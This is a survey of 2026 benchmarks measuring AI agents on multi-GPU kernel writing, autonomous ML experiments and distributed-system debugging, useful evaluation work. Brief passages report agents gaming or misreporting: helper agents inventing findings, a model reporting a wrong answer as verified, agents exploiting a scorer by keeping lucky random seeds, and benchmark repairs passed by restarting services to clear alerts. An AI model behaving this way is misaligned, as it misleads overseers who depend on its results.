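CommBench and Together AI's ParallelKernelBench are the two main sources of results on multi-GPU code. Both date from the middle of 2026, so they don't cover models released since. ParallelKernelBench has 87 problems drawn from real codebases. In each, a model must replace standard PyTorch communication with a kernel that moves data directly between GPUs in one machine. CommBench's 101 tasks are more varied and include communication between machines and supporting work such as setting up connections. The model completes them by filling gaps in an existing file.

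The table gives the results of one attempt per task for the models that took both tests. In Together AI's test, "fast" means faster than the standard version; in CommBench, it means at least 95% as fast as an expert's code.

| Model | Together AI: correct | Together AI: correct and fast | CommBench: correct | CommBench: correct and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 25% | 57% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 14% | 34% | 21% |
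| GLM-5.1 | 7% | 2% | 30% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 0% | 20% | 13% |

The two tests rank the models in the same order, which is some reassurance that they measure something real. The summary of Together AI's post says that fewer than a quarter of the correct solutions beat the standard version, but in the post's own results, 22 of GPT-5.5's 28 did. However, Arora (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Fast Multi-GPU Kernels?*, reports that most of the simple baselines run at less than half the speed that the hardware allows. Ma and colleagues found that eight of GPT-5.5's 51 measurable solutions in CommBench were more than 40% slower than the experts' code.

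Together AI's scores also vary by type of problem. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 12 problems in context parallelism, which divides a long input among GPUs, but only 2 of 17 in tensor parallelism and 1 of 9 in data parallelism. Together AI notes that the successes were mostly in patterns common in open-source code. Models therefore seem to do best where they have seen similar solutions, much as Hume found with his data-rearrangement problem.

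In CommBench the effect of familiarity is even clearer. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all four tasks based on NCCL, NVIDIA's widely used communication library, and none of the 12 based on MSCCL++, a more specialised one. On one hard MSCCL++ task, no model produced code that compiled. Most of the models called functions that the library doesn't have, and the task couldn't test whether any of them could coordinate the GPUs.

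An engineer in that position would open the library's files and look up the functions. Ma and colleagues suggest giving models the documentation, which an agent working in a real codebase could often find without help. These failures seem to come more from a lack of access than a lack of ability, so CommBench probably underestimates what a well-equipped agent could do.

Models also fail at coordination itself, even on a single GPU. In one CommBench task that every model failed, some threads produce data, others consume it, and the model has to write the barrier that synchronises them. GPT-5.5 wrote a few lines of code in which the consumers ran first, and the program hung because they were waiting for data that the producers never got a chance to supply. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview put the threads in the same wrong order, but their programs finished and gave wrong results.

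If slow feedback were the main difficulty, repeated testing should solve most of these problems, since each test is short. In CommBench, it helps a great deal. When Ma and colleagues gave the cheaper models additional rounds, up to roughly the cost of one GPT-5.5 attempt, Opus 4.7 rose from 34% to 61% correct and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 37% to 66%. Their code also became faster, and 46% of Gemini's solutions were then both correct and competitive with the expert's. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 20 solved tasks to 42 over five rounds. It gained eight of those in the last round, so it may not have reached its limit.

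However, DeepSeek improved mainly on common libraries, and after five rounds it still had not solved any MSCCL++ task. In the barrier task, it omitted a required part of an instruction and repeated the mistake in each of the next three rounds, despite the compiler's error messages. Fast feedback shows that code is wrong, but a model can correct it only if it has or can find the right information.

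Feedback helped less in Together AI's experiment with Gemini 3 Pro. The harness raised the model's score from 24 correct solutions to 35, but taking the best of three independent attempts, without feedback, had already raised it to 30. The rest of the harness, including the compiler, tests and measurements, added only five correct solutions, although it added seven to the number that beat the standard version. Together AI blames the remaining failures on poor coordination between ranks and on choosing the wrong way to move data.

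Nobody has published a proper comparison showing how much harder this is than writing a kernel for one accelerator. That would require the same model, the same number of attempts and tasks matched for difficulty. Comparing existing results directly would wrongly suggest that this is easier. GPT-5.5 wrote correct and faster code for 25% of Together AI's problems, while the best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch on less than 20% of KernelBench, but more than a year of progress separates the two results.

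Comparing systems that can test and revise their code is somewhat fairer. KernelEvolve got every KernelBench task right, while the best scores with feedback on communicating kernels were 40% in Together AI's test and 66% in CommBench. This difference overstates the effect of adding GPUs, because KernelEvolve is a much more elaborate system than either harness and many KernelBench tasks are simple, but it is large enough that a real gap is likely. Slow feedback can explain little of the gap, since a test in these benchmarks takes far less time than a large training run.

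## Tests of running machine-learning experiments

A kernel test mostly measures how well an agent writes code, which is only part of running an experiment. To find out whether a small model learns faster with a different step size, for example, an agent has to implement the change, launch a run, monitor it, repair whatever breaks, interpret the result and decide what to run next. Debugging a large job consists mostly of the last four steps, so a test that scores only the code is a poor guide to how well an agent can debug one.

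Agents did badly on early tests of this kind. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, 2026) drew 461 tasks from 51 AI papers. The leading agents of 2025 scored 20–35% on single aspects such as design or implementation, but only 0.5% of their experiments were complete and would run. For comparison, an agent that gets each of four independent parts right 27% of the time gets all four right about 0.5% of the time. Two other benchmarks from 2025, ML-Dev-Bench and one based on past records in the NanoGPT speedrun, also tested models that are now well out of date.

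Newer tests usually leave all six parts to the agent. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives the agent one H100 GPU and a fixed number of hours to improve a small model, with no user to ask for help. *AlphaLab* (2026) has four H100s and 12 to 48 hours. On its language-model task, with a 20-minute computing budget, it reached a validation loss 22% lower than the same model did in a single attempt. In *RSI-Master* (2026), agents have 12 hours to train a 4-billion-parameter model on one GPU or a 35-billion-parameter model on eight. These scores depend mainly on the final model, so they don't show which part of the work went wrong when an agent does badly.

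### Telling an improvement from noise

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. However, the record doesn't show how much a person directed the search or how many attempts failed first.

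In July 2026 METR (2026) reported its own runs with six models, each of which had up to five days and $10,000 for model use and GPUs. Opus 4.8 made the training code about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but their gains were noise and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. METR ran every solution with a claimed improvement more than 40 times. At about 86 seconds each, 40 runs fit into an hour on one machine, but nobody could check a training run of several weeks this way.

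The agents' experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, or $7,000 to $9,000 if an agent spent the full budget. Two of the speedrun's most prolific contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. METR attributes the agents' higher spending partly to its harness, which gave them constant access to four machines. It estimates that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, which METR calls highly uncertain, Opus 4.8's gain would have cost about $3,750 in wages.

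Two of the agents' changes involved diagnosis. Opus 4.8 stopped the program from intermittently running out of memory by removing a warm-up step that created about 49 GiB of data. GPT-5.5 measured step times from its training logs and rewrote the code that loads data, a change the speedrun's maintainer considered the best idea of the batch. Agents can therefore find faults in a job on eight GPUs, at least when a trial takes less than two minutes.

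A separate track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of minutes. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks of May. The runs used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, an average of 1.4 per run, or about 10 minutes on eight GPUs. Opus 4.7 reduced the count to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days, about one every four minutes.

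A larger comparison, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, followed in August. It covers 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200s and no internet access, for up to eight days. The agents started at 3,290 steps. Fable 5 cut this to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the best human claim of 2,600. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. These are each model's best results. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so a typical run would do worse.

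Almost all the models found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models gave up on an approach after one run, or took their own crashes as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 dropped one technique twice because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered without being told that the same code with the same random seed gives slightly different results, because GPUs are not fully deterministic.

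Engineers need the same skills to diagnose an intermittent fault. Prime Intellect's results suggest that models differ widely in these skills, so an engineer's bad experience with one model may be a poor guide to another released in the same year.

### Sound engineering, rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that, unlike the speedrun, have no set goal or score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One was whether changing a model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

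For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, and access to the open web. The papers' original authors, who knew that an AI had written the work, then reviewed it as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and using hundreds of GPU-hours. When four rented GPU instances kept crashing on start-up, one agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. People had to fix a bug in the harness and supply credentials, and they later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't have to help with the experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

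Helper agents invented or misreported findings five times, which could have spoiled the results. The lead agent, which had been instructed to check their work, caught every case. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, the same model had left out a helper's warning and reported a wrong answer as verified. The explicit instruction to check may explain the difference, but there are too few cases to be sure.

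Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to small or artificial datasets, poorly justified experiments and nearly unreadable prose. In the paper on tabular data, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example".

Both agents gave up too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a negative result. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

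Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Its paper had many of the same flaws, which makes the first harness a less likely cause, but two research questions are a very small sample. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and that this could have influenced their design and interpretation.

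The agents ruled out ideas on weak evidence and didn't return to them, even though they had time and money left to run better experiments. Slow feedback therefore can't explain these failures. An agent with this habit could do badly on a hung job even with plenty of computing power, because it might dismiss the right cause after one misleading test and then spend days looking elsewhere.

### When a result has to hold on a larger model

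Agents can do much better when they receive a score for every attempt. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic project on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Each method's score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovers. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap.

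Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model use. The agents shared their findings and worked for 800 hours in total. People chose the problem and the score, and the agents chose and ran the experiments.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage over the two researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers as they liked to a program that scored them on the test data. Wen and colleagues found that agents exploited this by trying random seeds and keeping the lucky ones. They say that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limits were severe. However,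 the agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that they hadn't used to develop it.

The models were small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on its much larger model Sonnet 4, using its production training system. It tested a method that had recovered 78%, rather than the one that had recovered 97%, and the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The method relied on the model's own preferences between two answers, which were too weak on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out those preferences well enough and that a better technique might have worked.

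The agents found methods that suited particular models and data by trying a great many things. Since those methods failed to transfer, moving to a larger model may require another search, with far fewer attempts because each one takes longer. Nothing in the account suggests that the production job crashed or hung. One failed transfer is weak evidence about whether findings hold on larger models, and also about the separate question of whether an agent can keep a larger job running.

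Later results were better. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small models, and that the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In one example from the full report (Anthropic, 2026), a method for reducing deception in a 2-billion-parameter model also worked on one with 9 billion.

Sonnet 5 then worked directly on an early version of Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Trials averaged a little over an hour if the agent ran them one at a time. The best solution used only about 2,000 training examples, so the experiment was short even though the model was large. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent agents from experimenting on a production model, but jobs that are both large and long are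 harder.

A method that people, rather than AI agents, developed in the speedrun has transferred to large models. Developers used the method, called Muon, to update the models' weights when training Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### Why small tests rarely include hardware faults

*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on larger training jobs, which used 32 to 64 A100 GPUs at Amazon to train small models by reinforcement learning. A fixed pipeline prepares the code and starts the jobs. One agent studies the training curves, diagnoses problems and proposes new settings for the next phase. Another checks each run every 15 minutes and can stop it.

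In a chemistry task, the model began drifting rapidly from its starting point, and its answers grew longer without getting better. The run produced no error message, but the agent noticed the problem and corrected it by making the penalty for drifting five times as large. Accuracy on the validation questions rose from 31.0% to 33.2% over that phase, although the agent may have changed other settings too.

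The second agent stopped 62.1% of the runs early, which Fang and colleagues estimate saved 40–60% of the GPU time. It may have discarded some good runs, since there is no way to tell whether a stopped run would have recovered. The system still beat the alternatives on all four tasks, so it doesn't seem to have discarded too many. However, its agents work on settings for learning, and a bad setting usually shows up in the training curve, while a failing network card may not.

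The other tests are too small for agents to encounter many hardware faults. The table shows the estimated chance of at least one interruption in each test, based on the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run of about one interruption per 51,000 accelerator-hours. The accelerator-hour totals for METR's and Prime Intellect's tests assume that the GPUs were in use the whole time.

| Test | Accelerators | Length of one training run | Accelerator-hours | Chance of an interruption |
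|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RSI-Master*, larger model | 8 | up to 12 hours | 96 | 0.2% |
| *AlphaLab* | 4 | 20 minutes | up to 192 | 0.4% |
| Prime Intellect, August | 8 | about 10 minutes | up to 1,536 | 3% |
| METR, July | 32 | under 2 minutes | up to 3,840 | 7% |
| Fang and colleagues, per task | 32–64 | hours | 4,159–10,013 | 8–18% |

By contrast, a job on 10,000 accelerators would have almost five interruptions a day at the same rate. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI's version of the speedrun is smaller than any test in the table, using one H100 for less than a day.

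METR provided 32 GPUs across four machines so that agents could run several experiments at once, not a single 32-GPU job. The speedrun's rules fix the hardware at eight GPUs. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) includes a grade for scaling across several machines, but those results were not yet available in October. The grade will measure how well code scales, not whether an agent can find out why a job has stopped.

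Some faults occur only when several machines work together. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes training on 504 GPUs, lists communication timeouts and loss of network bandwidth among the problems its infrastructure has to detect. It also lists memory errors and overheating, which can occur in a small experiment too.

Checkpoints can make recovery harder. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), about training on the Aurora supercomputer, describes machines that keep running after a failure but produce NaN values. If nobody notices, the NaNs spread to the model's weights and then to its checkpoints, and restarting from one of those checkpoints reloads the corrupted weights. To prevent this, every rank checks its own loss and gradients. If a rank finds a NaN, the job stops and restarts without the machine that rank was running on.

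A run can also go wrong when all the machines are healthy. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the last 35 minutes of training loss every half hour and, if the loss is abnormal, restarts the run or returns it to an earlier checkpoint. The thresholds are fixed numbers, so engineers must adjust them if the normal range changes, and nothing stops the monitor from returning to the same checkpoint repeatedly. An agent might do better because it could notice the repetition and look for what the restarts have in common. But a wrong decision could discard hours of work on every accelerator in the job.

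Most research arguably doesn't require such jobs. The speedrun's contributors usually worked on a single GPU and moved to eight only for final tests. METR notes that laboratories can check some improvements with little compute, particularly in post-training and inference, and can test pretraining ideas on small models first. An agent useful only for small experiments could therefore help with most of a laboratory's experiments.

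Small experiments may make up most of a laboratory's runs but account for little of its computing. If a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments of 10 accelerator-hours each and one training run of a million accelerator-hours, the experiments are more than 99.9% of its runs but use only about 1% of its accelerator-hours. Anthropic describes most AI progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and says that Claude excels at this kind of work. The tests support that claim for experiments on one machine, where agents often fix what breaks, but they provide much less evidence about how agents perform after scaling up.

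## Benchmarks of debugging distributed systems

Most tests of machine-learning experiments run on a single machine, so they include few faults in which one process fails because of another. Engineers have long dealt with such faults in databases, messaging services and other distributed systems, whose processes coordinate by sending messages. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents find or repair old bugs in such systems. Neither involves accelerators, but one compares the same models, in the same harness, on bugs confined to one process and bugs that span several.

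### The same bugs with and without evidence

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) contains 60 bugs that developers had already fixed in 13 open-source systems. Most come from key-value stores (simple databases that look up a value by its name), messaging systems, and consensus libraries, which let several servers agree on a shared sequence of events. The agent receives a description of the symptom and the code as it was before the fix. After the agent edits the code, a hidden test checks whether the fault is gone, so the repair doesn't have to match the developers' own.

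Each model attempts every bug twice, once with only the symptom and once with added debugging context, such as logs or notes on the code. Each attempt is limited to $5, 450 steps and 30 minutes. The table shows the average success rate of ten models.

| Tier | What a diagnosis has to cover | Bugs | Symptom only | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordination between servers and the timing of events | 31 | 31.0% | 50.0% |
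| 2 | The state of several processes | 15 | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| 3 | One process and the input that triggers the fault | 14 | 67.9% | 77.1% |

Given only the symptom, the models repaired single-process bugs at more than twice the rate of the hardest distributed ones. Every system, including those with several servers, ran in a single container, so no agent had to wait for a cluster. Coordination between processes therefore seems to make debugging harder even without the long waits of a large training job. However, the tiers also differ in other ways. About ten of the 14 bugs in tier 3 are crashes triggered by a particular input, and a crash is usually easier to trace than a silent inconsistency between two servers.

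The models differed widely on DDBench's 31 hardest bugs. Given only the symptom, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 51.6% and GPT OSS, an open model from OpenAI, repaired 6.5%. Six of the ten models also have published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular code-repair test made up mostly of single-process bugs. Their scores on that test are within 7 points of each other, but their scores on DDBench's hardest bugs span 42 points. Opus 4.6, for example, leads GLM 5 by only 3 points on SWE-bench Verified but by almost 23 on DDBench. A good score on ordinary code repair is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles distributed bugs.

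The exact ranking is much less certain. A single bug changes a model's score by more than 3 points, and each model had only one attempt per condition. Yan and colleagues found statistically significant differences in only six of the 15 pairs among those six models, and five of those six pairs included GLM 4.7, the weakest. The newest models are also missing, since Opus 4.6 dates from February.

### What the added context contributes

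All ten models did better on the hardest tier when given context. Across 310 pairs of attempts without and with context, 72 went from failure to success and 13 from success to failure. GLM 4.7's success rate rose from 9.7% to 48.4%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 41.9% to 67.7%, overtaking Opus 4.6. Opus repaired only four more bugs with context but used 61% fewer tokens. Averaged over all the models, context shortened the search for the fault, bringing the first edit forward from step 32 to step 21, while the number of edits stayed at about three.

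Raft-268, a bug in a consensus library, closely resembles a hung training job. During shutdown, one part of the program waits for a message from another part that has already stopped. An agent could infer this from the code, but only by considering many possible orders of events. The added context for this bug was a stack dump showing where the program was stuck, similar to the stack traces ByteDance collects from hung jobs. With it, four more models repaired the bug, and Kimi K2.5 finished in 36 steps instead of 225. The hardest tier has four concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of parallel operations. With added context, the success rate on these bugs rose from 30% to 75%.

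In another case, a ZooKeeper bug corrupted access permissions when the system recovered from a crash. Nine of the ten models failed to fix it when they had only the symptom and the code, although they read widely in the code. All ten succeeded after they received a table of the permissions after recovery. Evidently, the models had lacked only a record of what the running system had done.

DDBench runs each bug twice with different access to evidence, which comes close to a clean test of whether access or ability is the limit. The model failed both times in 142 of the 310 pairs (46%). More evidence of this kind would therefore help considerably, but many failures would remain. A larger budget might also eliminate some of those.

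The 19-point gain is probably more than an agent would get from raw logs. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, prepared all the context files. A typical set contains only 321 tokens, roughly half a page, so it must have left out almost everything irrelevant. The rules excluded the fix and any direct pointer to it but allowed notes on suspicious code. One sample note says that the code for restoring a snapshot uses the snapshot's last index for every registration, which sounds much like a diagnosis. Yan and colleagues did not test logs, traces and notes separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the notes. On a cluster that writes terabytes of traces a day, preparing such a half-page could be most of the work of debugging.

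### When accurate evidence misleads

Even correct evidence can mislead an agent. Kvrocks is a database in which a master server copies its data to replicas. In one of its bugs, the thread that sends data to a slow replica gets stuck while writing to the network. The replica falls behind, so the master has to keep old entries in its write-ahead log (a record of recent changes), and the master's disk fills up.

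The context for this bug was the output of a failing test, which accurately reported that the master's data had grown by 541,596 KB, exceeding the test's limit of 512 MB. Kvrocks also limits its write-ahead log to 512 MB by default. Opus 4.6 had read the faulty sending loop by step 15 but kept returning to this number, and it spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage engine's source code. At step 128 it identified the stuck network write, but thirty steps later it decided that the growth was purely a configuration issue. When time ran out, its patch only lowered some default settings. Without the context, the same model had changed the sending loop and finished in 49 steps.

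Yan and colleagues explain this by the number of causal steps between the observation and the fault. The stack dump in Raft-268 showed the blocked operation itself, while the disk measurement in Kvrocks was several steps removed from the stuck thread. The same explanation would apply to a timeout message from a healthy rank, which is accurate but names a process that is only waiting. Yan and colleagues present Kvrocks as an example of how a model can fixate on a clue, not as proof that the context lowered its chance of success. The patches written without context passed the hidden test with only about 6% to spare and lacked the timeout that the developers had added, so passing the test does not establish that they fully repaired the fault.

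### Finding the lines that cause a failure

DDBench scores the repair, so it can't show directly whether a failing agent misunderstood the fault or only wrote a bad patch. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) scores only the diagnosis. It contains 120 bugs from 11 systems. Three people inspected each bug and its historical fix, and marked the smallest blocks of code that caused the failure. Half of the blocks are no longer than four lines. The agent is given the original incident report, any attached evidence and the code before the fix, and has to identify the blocks responsible.

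Coverage is the share of the marked code that the agent finds, and precision is the share of the code it names that is marked. Suppose a bug has two marked blocks of four lines each, in different files. An agent names three blocks. The first includes two lines of one marked block, the second is in the same file as the other marked block but far from it, and the third is in an unrelated file. The agent found both files, so its file coverage is 100%. Its line coverage is two out of eight, or 25%. Its block coverage is 50%, because it reached one of the two marked blocks, and its block precision is one in three.

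Jiang and colleagues tested 13 models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which models work through a command line. The table shows results for five of them, averaged over three attempts at each bug.

| Model | File coverage | Line coverage | Block coverage | Block precision | Inconsistent bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 58.2% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 19 |
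| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 57.7% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 49.2% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 19 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 31.3% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 33 |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are too close to rank because their margins of error overlap almost completely. Both are clearly better than GPT-5.2-Codex, so newer models have improved. Still, more than half of the blocks Astra named were not among those marked. It named an average of 3.3 blocks per diagnosis, while each bug had an average of 1.8 marked blocks. Naming more blocks can raise coverage, but it also gives engineers more wrong suggestions to reject.

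A perfect score is probably unrealistic. Jiang and colleagues kept the three annotators' separate answers for 51 of the bugs. Before any discussion, these answers matched each other with a block coverage of about 86%, even though the annotators had seen the fix. An agent can also trace a failure correctly but blame a different, reasonable place. GPT-5.4 did this in four of 20 diagnoses that had scored zero. The other 16 were wrong or incomplete, so strict marking accounts for only a small part of the missing coverage.

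The wording of the incident report makes a large difference. For reports without a stack trace, Astra's block coverage was 94.8% when the text contained the exact name of a function at fault, and 65.6% when it named no file, class or function involved. A report of a hang in a training job often resembles the second case, because the person writing it knows only that the job has stopped.

### A ZooKeeper bug from symptom to cause

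One of the bugs, ZooKeeper-2845, shows how far a symptom can be from its cause. ZooKeeper keeps identical copies of small amounts of important data, such as settings, on several servers. One server is the leader, and a majority of the servers, called a quorum, must agree to a change before it takes effect. Suppose there are three servers, A, B and C, and C is the leader.

C receives a request to add an item and writes it to its log on disk. A and B restart before they receive the change, then form a new quorum without C, so the change doesn't take effect on them. C should discard the change when it rejoins. But an earlier improvement to ZooKeeper keeps the database in memory during a leadership election to shorten the interruption. C's in-memory database doesn't contain the new item, so C appears to agree with the others and receives no corrections. The unwanted entry stays in C's log. The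 next time C restarts, it replays the log and adds the item, which A and B don't have.

An engineer sees only that three servers that should be identical hold different data. The incident report describes elections, synchronisation and log replay, all of which played a part. Many agents therefore searched the directory containing the quorum code and produced a coherent explanation of how synchronisation went wrong. The annotators located the root cause in a different directory, in the function that shuts a server down. That function keeps the old database in memory, so the database and the log no longer match when the server restarts.

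Two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex had different results because of a few search terms. Both began by looking for code that retains the database. One then searched for synchronisation code and missed the cause, while the other also searched for "clear" and "shutdown" and found it. The scoring of this example is less clear because the paper gives two versions of the correct answer. One version consists of four lines in the shutdown function, while the other marks 35 lines there and adds a block in the quorum code. Under the second version, an agent that had looked only in the quorum directory would receive partial credit.

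### Committing early and changing the answer

Jiang and colleagues use the term "tunnel vision" for an agent's tendency to stay with an early explanation. To measure it, they checked 124 runs to see whether any file in the final diagnosis was among the first two source files the agent had opened. This was true of 98 runs, and 71 of those diagnoses were successful. In the other 26 runs, the agent blamed only files it had opened later, and nine of those diagnoses were successful.

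The difference doesn't prove that early commitment caused the failures. Harder bugs take longer to trace to the right file, and agents are more likely to fail on them anyway. Also, 103 of the runs used OpenCode, and Jiang and colleagues did not test Astra or Opus 5.5 in that harness. But the examples fit the results of other tests, such as research agents abandoning sound ideas after one weak experiment.

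The same agent can also give different answers to the same question. An agent counts as inconsistent on a bug if its block coverage varies by more than 20 percentage points across the three attempts. Even Astra was inconsistent on 14 of the 120 bugs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 36. In another ZooKeeper case, successful and failed runs both opened the log containing the decisive error. The successful runs searched it for "exception", while the failed ones looked at particular line numbers or at messages about elections.

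Running an agent several times recovers only part of what it misses. Always picking the best of three attempts would raise Opus 5.5's block coverage from 71.8% to 78.4%, which would recover less than a quarter of the missing coverage. Picking the best attempt also requires knowing the correct diagnosis, whereas engineers can compare kernels by timing them.

### What reading a codebase delivers

DistDebug-Bench also measures how well agents understand large codebases, which is usually counted among their strengths. Agents learn a lot from reading the code. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 66 incident reports that didn't contain the exact name of a file or function at fault. It identified 76.0% of the files and 46.7% of the functions when it had access to the code, compared with 42.7% and 21.1% when it had only the report and whatever it remembered about the projects.

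The strongest models now find about 85% of the faulty files. This would probably be very useful to an engineer new to a system, because it narrows the search from an enormous codebase to a few places. But an agent can find the right file and still not know what is wrong with it. Astra's line coverage is 28 points lower than its file coverage. Line coverage exaggerates the gap, since an answer that begins a few lines late loses points, but block coverage, which allows for small shifts, is still 13.5 points below file coverage.

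Astra's written explanations mentioned 83.3% of the functions at fault, but the code it blamed covered only 72.6% of the marked blocks. These figures count different things, but they suggest that agents sometimes describe the relevant code correctly without recognising it as the cause. An agent can explain what a function does by reading it and the code around it, but to blame the function for a failure, it must also rule out other explanations and establish what state the system was in when the function ran.

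Jiang and colleagues tested a repair agent on six bugs, giving it three attempts at each bug with a good diagnosis, three with a bad one and three without any. The agent edited the code at fault in nine of 18 attempts with a good diagnosis, two of 18 without a diagnosis, and none of 18 with a bad one. The sample is too small to show that a bad diagnosis is worse than no diagnosis, but a good one clearly helped. The part of the claim about explaining code therefore needs qualifying, because agents are good at finding and describing the relevant part of a large codebase but noticeably worse at identifying which lines caused a particular failure.

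### Faults in running services

In both benchmarks of historical bugs, the fault is always in the code. For another group of benchmarks, researchers start a working service, break something in it and ask an agent to fix it. Such repair work is called site reliability engineering. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) contains 90 of these problems on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and connects the parts of an online service. The agent can query measurements, logs and request traces, and change the running system. It first submits a diagnosis, which another model scores against a checklist, and then attempts a repair, which programs check on the live system.

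Clark and colleagues also ran the problems with noise, meaning small, temporary disturbances that have nothing to do with the fault.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
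| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Stratus is an agent designed for this kind of work, whereas Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. Noise reduced the share of correct diagnoses for all four combinations. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, and in several cases they found the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit. The same habit appears in DistDebug-Bench, but here the agents could test their ideas on a live system, so access to feedback evidently doesn't prevent it.

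The agents often repaired a fault they had misdiagnosed, in 22% to 62% of cases depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes the agent applied a standard remedy for the symptom, or tried something else after noticing that the failure persisted. ByteDance also gets many jobs running again before anyone knows why they failed, so an agent that is mediocre at diagnosis could still reduce the time a cluster is idle.

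SREGym includes 34 problems from two 2025 benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. AIOpsLab splits each incident into separate tasks, such as detecting, locating and repairing the problem, while ITBench covers a wider range of IT work. In the May results without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of these problems, Claude Code 60.8% and Codex 57.8%. Some of the original tests are easy to cheat. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could pass eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting parts of the service, which clears the alert without removing the fault.

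On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, the same three agents succeeded in 17.9%, 28.2% and 15.4% of runs. These problems include combinations of faults and faults below the application, such as failing disks. The figures are rough, because each is based on 39 runs and Claude Code did better with noise, at 48.7%. But the drop is large and occurs in all three agents.

Clark and colleagues simulated a partly damaged disk by making reads fail intermittently. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling and never suggested checking the disk. The usual disk tools might not have shown any damage, since the fault was simulated, but the agents didn't look. Blaming the code first would be a poor way to start debugging an accelerator cluster like ByteDance's, where most hangs came from infrastructure.

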